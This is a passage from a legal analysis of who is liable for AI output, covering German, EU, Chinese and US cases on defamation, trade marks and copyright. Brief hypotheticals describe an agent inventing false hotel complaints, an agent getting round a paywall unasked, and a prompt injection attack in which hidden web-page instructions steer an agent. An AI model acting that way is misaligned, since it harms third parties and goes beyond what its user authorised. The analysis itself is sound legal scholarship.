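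The Berlin judges put the AI features in the same category. In their view, Google supplied only the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. An attentive user would see from the links and previews that the AI was summarising search results, and would not expect Google to write anything of its own. This would hold even if the text did not expressly refer to its sources. Google also did not steer the answer, which depended on what third parties had published and how well it matched the question. The company had not shown that Google favoured its advertisers' websites.

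A claim under unfair competition law also failed, because a perfume seller and a search engine are not competitors. Google received no payment for mentioning the imitations, and any extra sales were a side effect.

The company had expressly stated that it was not accusing Google of failing to act after learning of other people's infringements, so LG Berlin II had no reason to decide what Google would owe as a contributor. A trade mark owner who sends a specific notice and gets no response could still bring that claim.

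### Different laws or different views of AI

Much of the split comes from the difference between the law on reputation and trade mark law. Authorship can decide a dispute about reputation without deciding one about trade marks. A magazine that prints a list of perfume imitations wrote the whole list, but it is not obviously using the brands to promote its own business. If the list falsely accused a perfume maker of fraud, the magazine would be liable for the accusation. One could therefore accept everything the Munich court wrote about authorship and still reject the perfume company's claim.

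The facts of the two cases also differed. The Berlin overviews summarised comparisons that already existed on other websites, whereas the worst accusation in the Munich case did not come from any website. The Munich court's most persuasive reason therefore did not apply in Berlin.

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) describes the core legal question in both cases, when a platform must treat AI output as its own statement, as "essentially the same". That description leaves out the special requirements of trade mark law, but it is right that the judges viewed nearly identical products differently. The Munich judges thought that users receive a complete answer and have no reason to check it, while the Berlin judges thought that users see a new format for search results.

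The courts also considered different kinds of control. LG München I asked who controls the system, while LG Berlin II asked who determines the particular answer. Both described Google's role accurately, because Google chooses the model and decides how it works, but nobody at Google decides what it will write about a publisher.

Control of the system seems the better test for an injunction. The Court of Justice requires control so that the recipient can obey the order, and Google could presumably filter a brand name out of its overviews. Control of the particular answer matters more for damages, where a court must decide whether the company is at fault. The Berlin result would be more secure if it rested only on the lack of commercial communication.

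Two earlier German cases support the Munich approach. In the Kiel case that Feng criticises, the portal had wrongly reported that a company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. Its software did not use the kind of AI behind a chatbot, but the operator was still directly liable. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court prohibited the operator of the chatbot Grok from spreading a false claim that the campaign group Campact was financed with taxpayers' money. Grok had posted the claim under its own account on X. Pfitzer considers the Grok case comparable to the Aachen decision.

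All four courts that ruled against the operator were protecting reputation, which suggests that the split is due more to the difference in law than to the difference in attitudes. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comment published before the Aachen order, the law firm Grünecker asked whether German courts were moving towards treating such companies as publishers. The regional courts are moving in that direction for false statements about people and businesses.

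Google announced an appeal against the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* lists the injunction as in force. The appeal can go no further than the higher regional court, because the BGH cannot review preliminary injunctions under German law. One of the parties would have to bring ordinary proceedings to get a ruling from the BGH. A German court could also refer the trade mark question to the Court of Justice, because the concept of use comes from EU law.

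### An agent that writes or acts in its user's name

AI Overviews appear on Google's own website, whereas an agent often writes on other people's websites under its user's name, as when the booking agent in Lisbon posts complaints about a hotel. Readers would take such a complaint for the customer's own words, and the developer's name would appear nowhere. If courts go by outward appearances, they would attribute the statement to the customer.

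If courts look at control, as LG München I also did, liability extends to the companies behind the agent. Google trained the model, designed the feature and offered it to the public. In the Lisbon case, those roles are divided among the laboratory, the start-up and the travel agency. The judges also described Google as the "provider" under the EU's AI Act, which means a company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name. The start-up is the provider of the booking agent, while the laboratory is the provider of the model. Direct liability would fit the laboratory best if it sold the agent itself, as OpenAI did with Operator.

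The concern that victims would have no one to sue is weaker if a named customer can delete the review, but not if the agent invents a reviewer or the customer is anonymous.

When an agent makes a payment, deletes files or breaks into a system, there is no statement for the company to adopt, so liability under Section 1004 depends on whose conduct caused the interference. The Munich argument that a company must accept responsibility for the results of an AI it offers extends easily to such acts. Drawing on the Berlin ruling, a company could answer that the user's instructions and the websites the agent visited determined what it did. This defence is most plausible in a prompt injection attack, where somebody hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them. The attacker then commits the primary wrong, and the company contributes by building an agent that could be tricked.

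If the company were directly liable, a court could order it to stop no matter how careful it had been, so the hotel would not have to find out which safeguards the company had or whether they were adequate. The hotel would still have to prove fault to get damages for the lost bookings.

The company would have a reason to check before the agent acts. It could compare a review with the record of the agent's work, just as an overview can be compared with its sources. If the record shows that the customer has not yet stayed at the hotel, the complaint about dirty sheets is false. It could also compare a payment with the user's instructions. When the start-up runs the agent, the laboratory may not have these records, which is a practical reason to hold the start-up directly liable. The company could hardly claim the special protection of search engines, because people can book a holiday without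 an agent.

An injunction might still do little for the hotel. The Munich order covers the listed claims as the overviews presented them. German courts extend such orders to violations that are the same in substance, but a complaint about noise differs in substance from one about dirty sheets. If the agent keeps inventing new complaints, the hotel has to keep going back to court unless the company corrects the tendency that produces them.

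## Copyright cases against AI services in Germany and China

A user who asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a pop song may receive an unlawful copy. The infringer could be the user or the company whose model produced the lyrics. The Munich judges, who had to decide whose statement a text was in the dispute over AI Overviews, have to decide in copyright cases who made the copy. A company that made the copy may owe damages.

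### From disturber to perpetrator

The European rule comes from two disputes about uploads. A music producer sued YouTube over recordings of the singer Sarah Brightman that users had posted, and the publisher Elsevier sued the file-hosting company Cyando over medical textbooks. The BGH referred both cases to the EU's Court of Justice, which decided them together in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021).

EU law gives copyright owners the exclusive right to communicate their works to the public, which includes putting them online. A user who uploads a song without permission infringes this right. The Court of Justice held that the platform infringes it too, but only if it plays a deliberate role in giving people access to the unlawful copy. Making a profit is not enough by itself. A platform plays such a role if it knows of a particular infringing file and fails to delete or block it promptly. It also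 does so if it knows or should know, in general terms, that users are sharing works illegally, yet fails to take the technical measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. The same applies if it helps select the infringing content, offers tools made for illegal sharing or knowingly promotes such sharing.

In 2022 the BGH applied this rule to YouTube and held that liability as a perpetrator replaces disturber liability where the rule applies. A contributor that neglects its duties is therefore treated as a primary wrongdoer. The duties stayed much the same, since a platform still has to act on notices and prevent repeat infringements. But a perpetrator owes damages if it acted intentionally or negligently, while a disturber owes none. Suppose a platform ignores a notice about a song for six months, and a licence for that period would have cost €3,000. A disturber would have to remove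 the song and pay for the warning letter, and a perpetrator would also owe the €3,000.

The change does not extend to the right of reproduction, which covers making copies. For that right, the BGH still uses principles from criminal law to decide who is a perpetrator and who merely took part. The maker of a copy is whoever carries out the technical act of copying. A chatbot that displays lyrics may infringe both rights, because it gives the public access to the text and stores a copy in the user's chat history.

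### Nine song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. The songs included Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and a children's song about Christmas baking. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics, chorus or first verse of each song, and it returned them with some changes. ChatGPT did not search the web for any of the answers, and the lawyers had turned off web search in the customised versions they used. The lyrics had been in OpenAI's training data.

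The regional court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judges found that OpenAI's models had *memorised* the lyrics, meaning that training had fixed the text in the models' parameters, the numbers that determine what a model produces. They accepted the models' output as sufficient proof, because simple prompts produced text matching the originals. They did not require anyone to locate a song within the model, because a text scattered across many parameters is still fixed there and can be made readable again. The court therefore found unlawful copies both in the models and in their answers.

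EU law permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, unless the owner has opted out. The court held that this exception covers the copies a company makes when it assembles training data, but not the copies memorised in the model.

OpenAI argued that it offered a general-purpose model and that the court should limit its liability, as other courts had done for search engines and platforms. The judges replied that OpenAI had selected the training data and had designed and trained the models, while the prompts had supplied none of the content. OpenAI therefore had control over the act, which is the criminal law test for a perpetrator, and the users had merely triggered the copying. The judges contrasted this with online services for recording internet radio, where the user makes the copy because the service supplies only the equipment.

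In the court's view, OpenAI also misunderstood the purpose of *YouTube and Cyando*. The extra conditions in that ruling extend liability to companies that take part indirectly, so they can't excuse a company that itself provides access to the work. The judges added that OpenAI would meet these conditions even if they applied, because it played a central role and had known since at least 2021 that its models memorised text.

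The judges accepted that a user might take over control by provoking an infringing output, but they did not think GEMA had done so. That conclusion is debatable for the customised chatbots, because their instructions described them as experts who knew every song lyric and could reproduce it correctly and completely. However, GEMA's lawyers also put their questions to the ordinary chatbot.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringements, under threat of a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to disclose its revenue from them. It also held OpenAI liable for damages because it had been at least negligent. The court rejected only the claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The case is now before Munich's higher regional court.

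This result is much harsher than a review duty. According to the judgment, researchers have not found a method that prevents a model from ever reproducing its training data. An indirect disturber could defend itself against an injunction by showing that it had done everything one could reasonably expect, but a direct infringer cannot. Even a filter that kept all the lyrics out of the answers would not be enough, because the copies would remain in the model. To comply fully, OpenAI would presumably have to remove the lyrics from the model or obtain GEMA's permission.

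The finding also affects companies that did not train the model. If the model's parameters contain a copy of a song, a start-up that downloads the model onto a German server makes another copy, even if its booking agent never outputs any of the lyrics. A start-up that only sends requests to the developer's servers avoids this problem.

### 338 prompts for six songs

The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in a case against Suno, an American company whose service generates songs from text prompts. LG München I (2026) concerned the music, not the lyrics, of six songs: "Forever Young", "Big in Japan", "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5" (only the chorus). GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt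 four times for "Mambo No. 5", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 176 times for "Atemlos". The total for all six songs was 338. By its own account, GEMA then chose the output that showed each infringement most strikingly.

Suno replied that its model contained learned patterns, not songs, and that its parameters could not hold even one percent of the training data. It blamed any resemblance between an output and a song on the user, who had entered the full lyrics again and again. According to Conventus Law's analysis of the judgment, the court answered that GEMA had claimed only that the model stored these six works, not everything, and that research links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training data. The court also reasoned that lyrics determine which syllables are stressed but not how the melody moves, since a composer could set the same words to completely different music,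 so the original melody must have come from the model.

The number of attempts did not change the judges' minds either. In their view, a prompt steers the model only if it pushes towards a particular result, for example by making suggestions. Repeating an identical prompt does not do this, because the probabilities stay the same each time. That is correct about the model, but someone who tries 176 times and picks the best result does influence which song the court hears. Such selection would be a serious problem if the match were only a few notes that any pop song might contain. It is less of a problem for "Atemlos", where the court found that the output had taken both the melody and the way the song builds up.

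The number of attempts needed to produce a copy affects how often infringement occurs in practice. If one prompt in 176 produces a copy and 10,000 users enter that prompt, about 57 of them will receive one. The court considered even this rate sufficient for Suno to reach a public. However, GEMA's argument under the right to make a work available on demand failed, because that right requires that people can get the work when they choose, and a user who needs 176 attempts cannot. GEMA won instead under the general right of communication to the public, which Suno infringed by offering a model from which users could retrieve the songs.

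The court held that Suno, too, was a direct infringer because it was responsible for what its model produced in response to open-ended prompts. For the same reason, the court refused Suno the EU's exemption for hosts, which protects companies that store other people's content. It also rejected compliance with the EU's AI Act as a justification. It added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the text and data mining exception does not permit training on protected works at all. The court also prohibited Suno from copying the songs for training in the United States, although it is uncertain whether an American court would enforce that part. Suno can appeal the decision.

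Conventus Law points out that direct liability depended on findings that the model had memorised the works and that open-ended prompts made it reproduce them. This reasoning would not cover a company whose model memorised nothing or infringed only when users' prompts steered it to do so. A court would then have to treat the company as an intermediary and examine its role and intent separately. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to show that users steered the output and to keep logs that would prove it.

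### The argument that users are responsible

*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026), a study by several scholars with funding from Google, concludes instead that users are responsible for what they prompt a chatbot to produce. It also argues that chatbot summaries of news do not infringe publishers' rights if they paraphrase the article and use only very short extracts, and that the text and data mining exception covers training unless the copyright owner has opted out.

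There is a good case for this view of responsibility. A general-purpose chatbot acts only when given a task, and the user decides whether that task is to write a new song or recite an old one. The user also knows how the result will be used. The company can't distinguish a teacher who wants one verse for a lesson from a seller who prints the lyrics on T-shirts, because both may type the same question. Photocopiers and video recorders became widely available partly because their makers were not liable for every copy their customers made. If developers are liable for every output, they may refuse many lawful requests, such as parodies and quotations, to avoid a few unlawful ones.

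A chatbot is comparable to a photocopier only when the user supplies the work, for example by uploading a novel and asking for a copy. When a user who doesn't have the lyrics of "Männer" asks for them, the lyrics come from the model, whereas a photocopier has no songs stored in it. The user also cannot find out which works a model has memorised or whether the company has paid for a licence. Only the developer can examine the training data before a user types a prompt.

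Making the user responsible could also leave the songwriter with no claim against anyone. German law lets private individuals make some copies for their own use. The Munich court denied this exception to OpenAI because companies cannot make private copies, but a teenager who asks for a lyric to sing along to might well qualify. Treating the user as the copier may therefore make the copying lawful in ordinary cases. That may be the right policy, but Germany normally compensates authors for private copying through a levy on devices, and a chatbot subscription includes no comparable payment.

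The Munich test seems better for memorised works because it assigns responsibility according to where the protected content came from. It is harder to apply when an agent writes the prompts. Suppose a user asks an agent for a video for a friend's fortieth birthday. The agent chooses "Forever Young", looks up the lyrics and sends them to a music generator with a description of the melody. The generator's developer could call this a steering prompt, but the user didn't write it and might not even know the song. The company behind the agent would then most plausibly be the party that provoked the copy.

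### A summary about dolphins

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided who is responsible for a chatbot's output, but a pending case raises the question. The Hungarian news website operator Like Company sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. Rijo (2026) recounts the company's example in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. One of Like Company's websites had reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described a 25-metre pool on the Tihany peninsula and critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment, none of which was in the article.

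Like Company relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the article. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether the provider reproduces a publication when a user's prompt refers to it and the chatbot displays part of the publication.

An Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) describes the case as the first to bring generative AI before the Court. The case concerns retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up web pages while it composes an answer, so the protected text comes from a website rather than the model's memory.

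According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar stresses that publishers own the wording of their articles and not the facts. In his view, a chatbot may infringe the right of reproduction if it reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall, or if its answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's form of expression that the user no longer needs the original. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as bad news for Google. But Rijo reports that Szpunar also thinks the dolphin summary probably does not infringe. The invented details presumably helped Google because they were not copied from the article, whereas in the Munich defamation case Google was liable because of invented details.

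Szpunar's view of responsibility falls between the Munich court's and the view that the user is to blame. He would hold the provider responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The second condition closely follows the Court's wording on platforms in *YouTube and Cyando*. A provider with good safeguards could therefore escape responsibility for an occasional infringing answer, a defence the Munich judges refused to OpenAI and Suno.

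Much would depend on what "inherent in its business model" means. If Google designed Gemini to answer questions about the news from other people's articles, a publisher could argue that reuse is the service's purpose. Google could answer that only the retrieval of facts is inherent and that close copying is a malfunction. Google's reading fits the second condition better, because the safeguards would hardly matter if every chatbot that retrieves articles met the first.

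An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations. If they follow it, courts in other EU countries will have to apply their answer to similar problems. The Munich court could still distinguish its own cases, which involved memorised songs and a different right. It had also found OpenAI and Suno liable under the platform criteria. But its main argument, that those criteria are irrelevant to a company whose own system displays the work, would be hard to maintain. Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the question about training, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. But he indicated that the text and data mining exception generally permits training, which is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's remark that the exception might not permit training on protected works at all.

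An agent browsing the web could infringe the publisher's right if it gets past a paywall to finish a research task, even if the user never asked it to get past the paywall. Under the test in Szpunar's opinion, the provider would then have to show that it had taken effective measures to stop its agents from doing so.

### Ultraman add-ons in Hangzhou

In the Munich cases the developer had trained the model on the protected works, whereas in a Chinese case users did the training. The defendant ran a website in Hangzhou where people could generate pictures with an open-source image model. They could also upload pictures to train a LoRA, a small add-on that makes the main model reliably draw a particular character or style. Some users trained add-ons on pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, and shared them on the site, where anyone could use them to create more Ultraman pictures.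 The character's Chinese licensee sued.

The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in September 2024 that the website had helped its users infringe the copyright but had not infringed it itself, because the users had supplied the pictures and trained and published the add-ons. Under Chinese law, an internet service is liable together with its users if it knows or should know of their infringement and fails to take the necessary measures. The court held that the website should have known of the infringement even without a notice, and ordered it to stop and to pay 30,000 yuan, or roughly $4,000. An appeal court upheld the decision in December 2024.

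The Chinese judges based each AI service's duty on the kind of service, how it made money, how obvious the infringement was and what the company could reasonably have done about it. What mattered most was how easily the operator could identify the infringement and how well it could intervene. The infringement was easy to identify because Ultraman is famous and the site displayed pictures of him alongside the add-ons. An add-on is a separate file that produces the same character again and again, so the website could have prevented thousands of infringing pictures by deleting one file.

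Both considerations also shape the German review duty, but the BGH usually expects a host to act only after it has been notified. The Hangzhou ruling is closer to the part of *YouTube and Cyando* under which a platform infringes if it should know about widespread illegal sharing and fails to take the measures a diligent operator would take. Both rulings are stricter than the American rule after *Cox v. Sony*, under which knowledge of customers' infringements is not enough for liability.

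The result depended on the users' role in the infringement. In February 2024 another Chinese court, the Guangzhou Internet Court, had held a website directly liable for Ultraman pictures that its image generator produced from ordinary text prompts. The website had bought access to the model from another company rather than training it. It had to pay 10,000 yuan and keep such prompts from producing the character. A travel agency or start-up that puts its own name on someone else's model could therefore be a direct infringer, while a website that hosts users' add-ons is a contributor.

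The Hangzhou test suits agents better than a rule based only on who made the copy, because it distinguishes between safeguards. Suppose a developer runs a store where users share add-ons for its agent, and one is advertised as a way to download films from streaming services without a subscription. The description makes the infringement easy to identify, and the developer can remove the add-on for everyone at once, so waiting for a film studio to complain would be hard to excuse. If a user tells the agent in a private session to copy a file from one folder to another, the developer can still suspend the account, but it can hardly tell whether the user has a licence for the file.

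When an add-on for an open-weight model appears on somebody else's website, the model's developer can see from the add-on's name that it infringes, but can't delete it or change the copies of the model on which it runs. Under the Hangzhou test the website would be responsible, since it can see the name and delete the add-on.

Much of what agents do wrong is harder to recognise than an image of Ultraman, which a reviewer can identify at a glance. If an agent posts a complaint about dirty sheets in a Lisbon hotel, a reviewer cannot tell from the text whether it is true. The test would therefore require little of the developer before the hotel objects, unless the agent's records contradict the complaint. A developer that keeps no such records could more easily say that it could not have known. Courts could prevent this by asking what the developer could have identified with reasonable records,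 an approach that the phrase "should have known" allows.

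## Cox v. Sony and American secondary copyright liability

American copyright law once had a similar rule: a company that knew of an infringement and kept contributing to it could owe damages. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about an internet provider whose customers shared music illegally. A contributor is now liable only if it intended the infringement. Few AI developers intend their users to infringe copyrights, so the ruling protects most of them against one branch of *secondary liability*, the American term for liability for someone else's infringement. The Court did not change the other branch, which requires neither knowledge nor intent.

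### Contributory and vicarious infringement

The Copyright Act does not define secondary liability, so the courts developed it. The law professor Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces the usual definitions to *Gershwin*, a 1971 appeals court ruling. *Contributory infringement* meant knowing of someone's infringing activity and inducing, causing or materially contributing to it. *Vicarious liability* applied to anyone who had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement.

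In copyright law, vicarious liability no longer requires an employment relationship. If a band plays songs in a club without a licence, the club's owner is vicariously liable, even without recognising any of the songs, because the owner earns money from the people who come to hear the band and can stop the performance. An agency that knowingly advertises the unlicensed concert could be a contributory infringer, even though it has no power over the band.

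Both branches can be expensive. Instead of proving an actual loss, a copyright owner can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

### From video recorders to file-sharing

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), two film studios sued Sony for selling the Betamax, a video recorder that people used to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court borrowed a rule from patent law and held, by five votes to four, that the seller of a product is not liable for its buyers' infringements if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax had such uses because people could record a programme and watch it later. Some broadcasters welcomed this, and the Court considered it fair use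 even when others did not.

File-sharing tested the rule. Napster let users copy music from one another's computers and kept a central index of the files. In 2001 an appeals court held that Napster could be a contributory infringer if it knew of specific infringing files and failed to act, and vicariously liable if it failed to use its ability to patrol the index. Napster could not comply with the resulting injunction, so it shut down.

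Napster's successors Grokster and StreamCast distributed software that worked without a central index, so they had no control over what users did with it. In *Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held them liable anyway, because a company that supplies a product in order to encourage copyright infringement must answer for the infringements its customers then commit. Lawyers call this *inducement*. The companies had courted former Napster users, had not tried to develop filters and earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The Court treated the lack of filters only as supporting evidence of that purpose and said it would not have been enough by itself. In Germany, by contrast, a missing safeguard can be the breach of duty that makes a contributor liable.

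Lower courts meanwhile developed a rule much closer to the German review duty. In a 2007 case against Amazon, an appeals court held that the operator of a computer system could be liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available through the system and failed to take "simple measures" to prevent further damage. That rule would have fit a case in which a developer's agents repeatedly copied a film from the same pirate site. The studio could have reported the site, and the developer would have had to block it.

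### 163,000 notices and a billion-dollar verdict

In 2013 and 2014, Sony Music and other record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing music. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy that began with polite requests and could end in disconnection. Over those two years, it disconnected 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

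A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and found the infringement wilful. It awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, Cox would have owed about $7.5 million. An appeals court then rejected vicarious liability and ordered a new trial on damages, but it upheld contributory liability because Cox had continued to serve customers it knew were infringing.

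All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement through specific acts that actively encouraged it, as in *Grokster*, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Cox had not promoted piracy, and it had sent warnings and suspended accounts. Its internet service also had many lawful uses.

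Thomas reasoned that when Congress wants to make one person liable for another's conduct, it normally says so in a statute. The Court was therefore "loath to expand" secondary liability beyond its precedents, and Thomas noted that the two forms it had recognised match those in patent law. Ochoa objects that the majority treats a service like a product. Sony had no further contact with Betamax buyers, but a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and may learn which of them infringe. The objection applies equally to AI developers that run their models on their own servers.

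The record companies also relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Its safe harbour protects online services from liability for their users' infringements if the services meet certain conditions, including having a reasonable policy for disconnecting repeat infringers. A court had earlier ruled that Cox did not qualify because it had not properly carried out such a policy. The companies argued that Congress would have had little reason to create the safe harbour if providers could not be liable for continuing to serve infringers.

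The Court answered that the safe harbour is only a defence and creates no duty. The statute provides that a company's failure to qualify must not count against its other defences, and the copyright owner must still prove that the company is liable. Cotropia and Gibson (2026) add in *Getting Online Copyright Right* that Congress wanted to protect services in 1998 while the courts worked out the law, and was not trying to define liability itself. Some courts had suggested that platforms could be liable for infringements they knew nothing about.

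### Justice Sotomayor and aiding and abetting

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority had limited secondary liability without a good explanation. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, which American law generally imposes on people who help someone commit a wrong and intend that person to succeed.

Sotomayor relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed by an ISIS gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting ISIS use their platforms. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the companies must have knowingly and substantially assisted the attack itself, not just ISIS in general, and that the relatives had not alleged this.

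Under Sotomayor's approach, a court could still infer intent if a provider went ahead while substantially certain that a wrong would follow. Cox knew too little to meet that standard, because a notice identified a household's connection but not the person who had shared the song, who could have been any family member or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also supplied universities, hospitals and smaller internet providers, where thousands of people used a single connection.

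AI companies often know more about what their customers are doing than Cox did, because an agent account usually belongs to one person and the log records what that person asked for. Suppose a customer has used an agent to copy forty films from pirate sites, and the company's safety staff have read the log. If the company keeps serving the customer, Sotomayor's test might make it liable for the next film the customer copies. The majority's test would not, unless the company had encouraged the copying or offered a tool with no use besides infringement.

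*Cox* is a copyright ruling, so it does not directly govern cases in which an agent defrauds someone or defames a hotel. *Taamneh* is the more useful precedent for such wrongs because it drew on general principles of aiding and abetting. Under those principles, a developer does not aid every fraud committed with its agents merely by knowing that criminals use them. The victim would have to connect the developer to the particular fraud, for instance by showing that staff had seen the scam in progress and knowingly continued to help.

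Trade mark law remains stricter than copyright law for now. Under *Inwood*, a 1982 Supreme Court ruling, a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing a mark. Ochoa points out that this is nearly the standard *Cox* rejected, though "reason to know" is closer to negligence, and predicts that defendants will challenge it. Until they succeed, a developer may have to take a notice about an agent selling fake watches more seriously than one about an agent copying songs.

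### Claims against AI companies since March 2026

A contributory claim needs a direct infringer other than the defendant. In chatbot cases, copyright owners have usually pointed to the user who typed the prompt. That was difficult even before *Cox*. In a dispute between music publishers and Anthropic over song lyrics, a court first dismissed the publishers' secondary claims because they alleged only that unidentified users might ask Claude for lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). By October 2025 the publishers had amended their claims, and Loeb & Loeb reported that the court let them proceed on the basis that Anthropic had knowingly allowed such outputs.

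*Cox* removed the basis for claims that rest on knowledge alone. In June 2026, OpenAI asked for judgment against the *New York Times* and other news publishers, which agreed to drop their claim that the company had materially contributed to its users' infringements. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes the August orders, in which Judge Stein dismissed that claim against OpenAI and Microsoft for good. He also refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new theories against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints. This reason is procedural, so the order does not establish that the new theories would have failed.

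The publisher Ziff Davis gave up a similar claim, but Stein dismissed the part about several newer models, including o3 and GPT-5, without prejudice, so Ziff Davis may sue over them again. Publishers led by Advance Local Media also dropped their contributory claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (2026).

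Plaintiffs have done better when they allege that the defendant did more than provide a general-purpose service. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors alleged that the chip maker gave its customers scripts for downloading The Pile, a dataset that included pirated books. NVIDIA replied that the scripts belonged to a development platform with many lawful uses, but the court let the claim proceed in May 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that the court looked at the scripts rather than the whole platform, and that the plaintiffs had alleged the scripts' only purpose was to speed up infringement. The court also accepted that distributing such code could be inducement even without advertising.

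This reasoning could apply separately to each tool a developer gives an agent. An agent that can browse, write and make payments plainly has lawful uses. But if its developer adds a tool that only removes copy protection from films, a court could find that tool tailored to infringement without finding the same of the rest of the agent.

Marketing can also keep a claim from being dismissed. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, which makes the video generator Hailuo. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, MiniMax used clips of the studios' characters in its promotional material and sponsored tutorials on making content like "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park." MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) reports that in May the judge refused to dismiss the claims, writing that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional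 acts of direct and secondary infringement".

The studios are also suing the image-generation company Midjourney, which has asked for judgment on the contributory claim because of *Cox*. The studios replied in August that the ruling does not protect companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. They are right about the law, since inducement liability survived *Cox*, but they still need evidence that Midjourney actively encouraged infringement. Midjourney argues that the studios rely partly on the conduct of other people and that it is not responsible for that conduct.

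The reading of *Cox* most favorable to copyright owners comes from a case that did not involve AI. A photographer had sent Twitter more than 100 notices and, by his account, Twitter had ignored them all. Within a week of *Cox*, a California court let his claims proceed. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the court distinguished the two companies in a footnote, because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This distinction is hard to reconcile with the majority opinion, because ignoring a notice does not encourage infringement, and the Supreme Court had repeated that failing to prevent infringement is not enough by itself. If other courts follow the footnote, however, AI developers will need at least a working procedure for handling notices.

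The need to prove intent has also changed whom copyright owners sue. In another lawsuit against Anthropic, the music publishers moved their contributory claim from the company to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founder Benjamin Mann. *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) suggests that the publishers wanted to focus on what the two men intended. If such claims succeed, executives will have a personal reason to be careful about what they order and write.

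The rulings against NVIDIA, MiniMax and Twitter were preliminary. The judges assumed the allegations were true and asked whether they would support a claim, so the copyright owners must still prove them.

None of this helps an AI company that itself infringes. Direct infringement requires neither intent nor knowledge, and the August orders did not affect the news publishers' direct claims against OpenAI. If American judges agreed with the Munich court that the company makes the copy when its chatbot outputs memorised lyrics, *Cox* would be irrelevant to claims over those lyrics.

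### Subscriptions, usage fees and control

The first condition of vicarious liability is that the defendant has both the legal right and the practical ability to stop the infringement. Ochoa reports that most courts consider the power to end a customer's access sufficient. A developer that runs its model on its own servers would therefore meet this condition, unlike the developer of an open-weight model. The writers suing NVIDIA failed on this condition because they showed only that the company controlled its own tools, not that it controlled what customers did with them. The court allowed them to try again.

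Cox escaped vicarious liability because the second condition, a direct financial benefit, was not met. The appeals court reasoned that subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, so Cox would have earned the same if they had all stopped infringing. Subscribers with twenty or more notices paid higher fees for their heavier data use, but they might have wanted the data for lawful streaming or video games, and nobody had shown that they paid more in order to infringe. The Supreme Court declined to review this part of the ruling.

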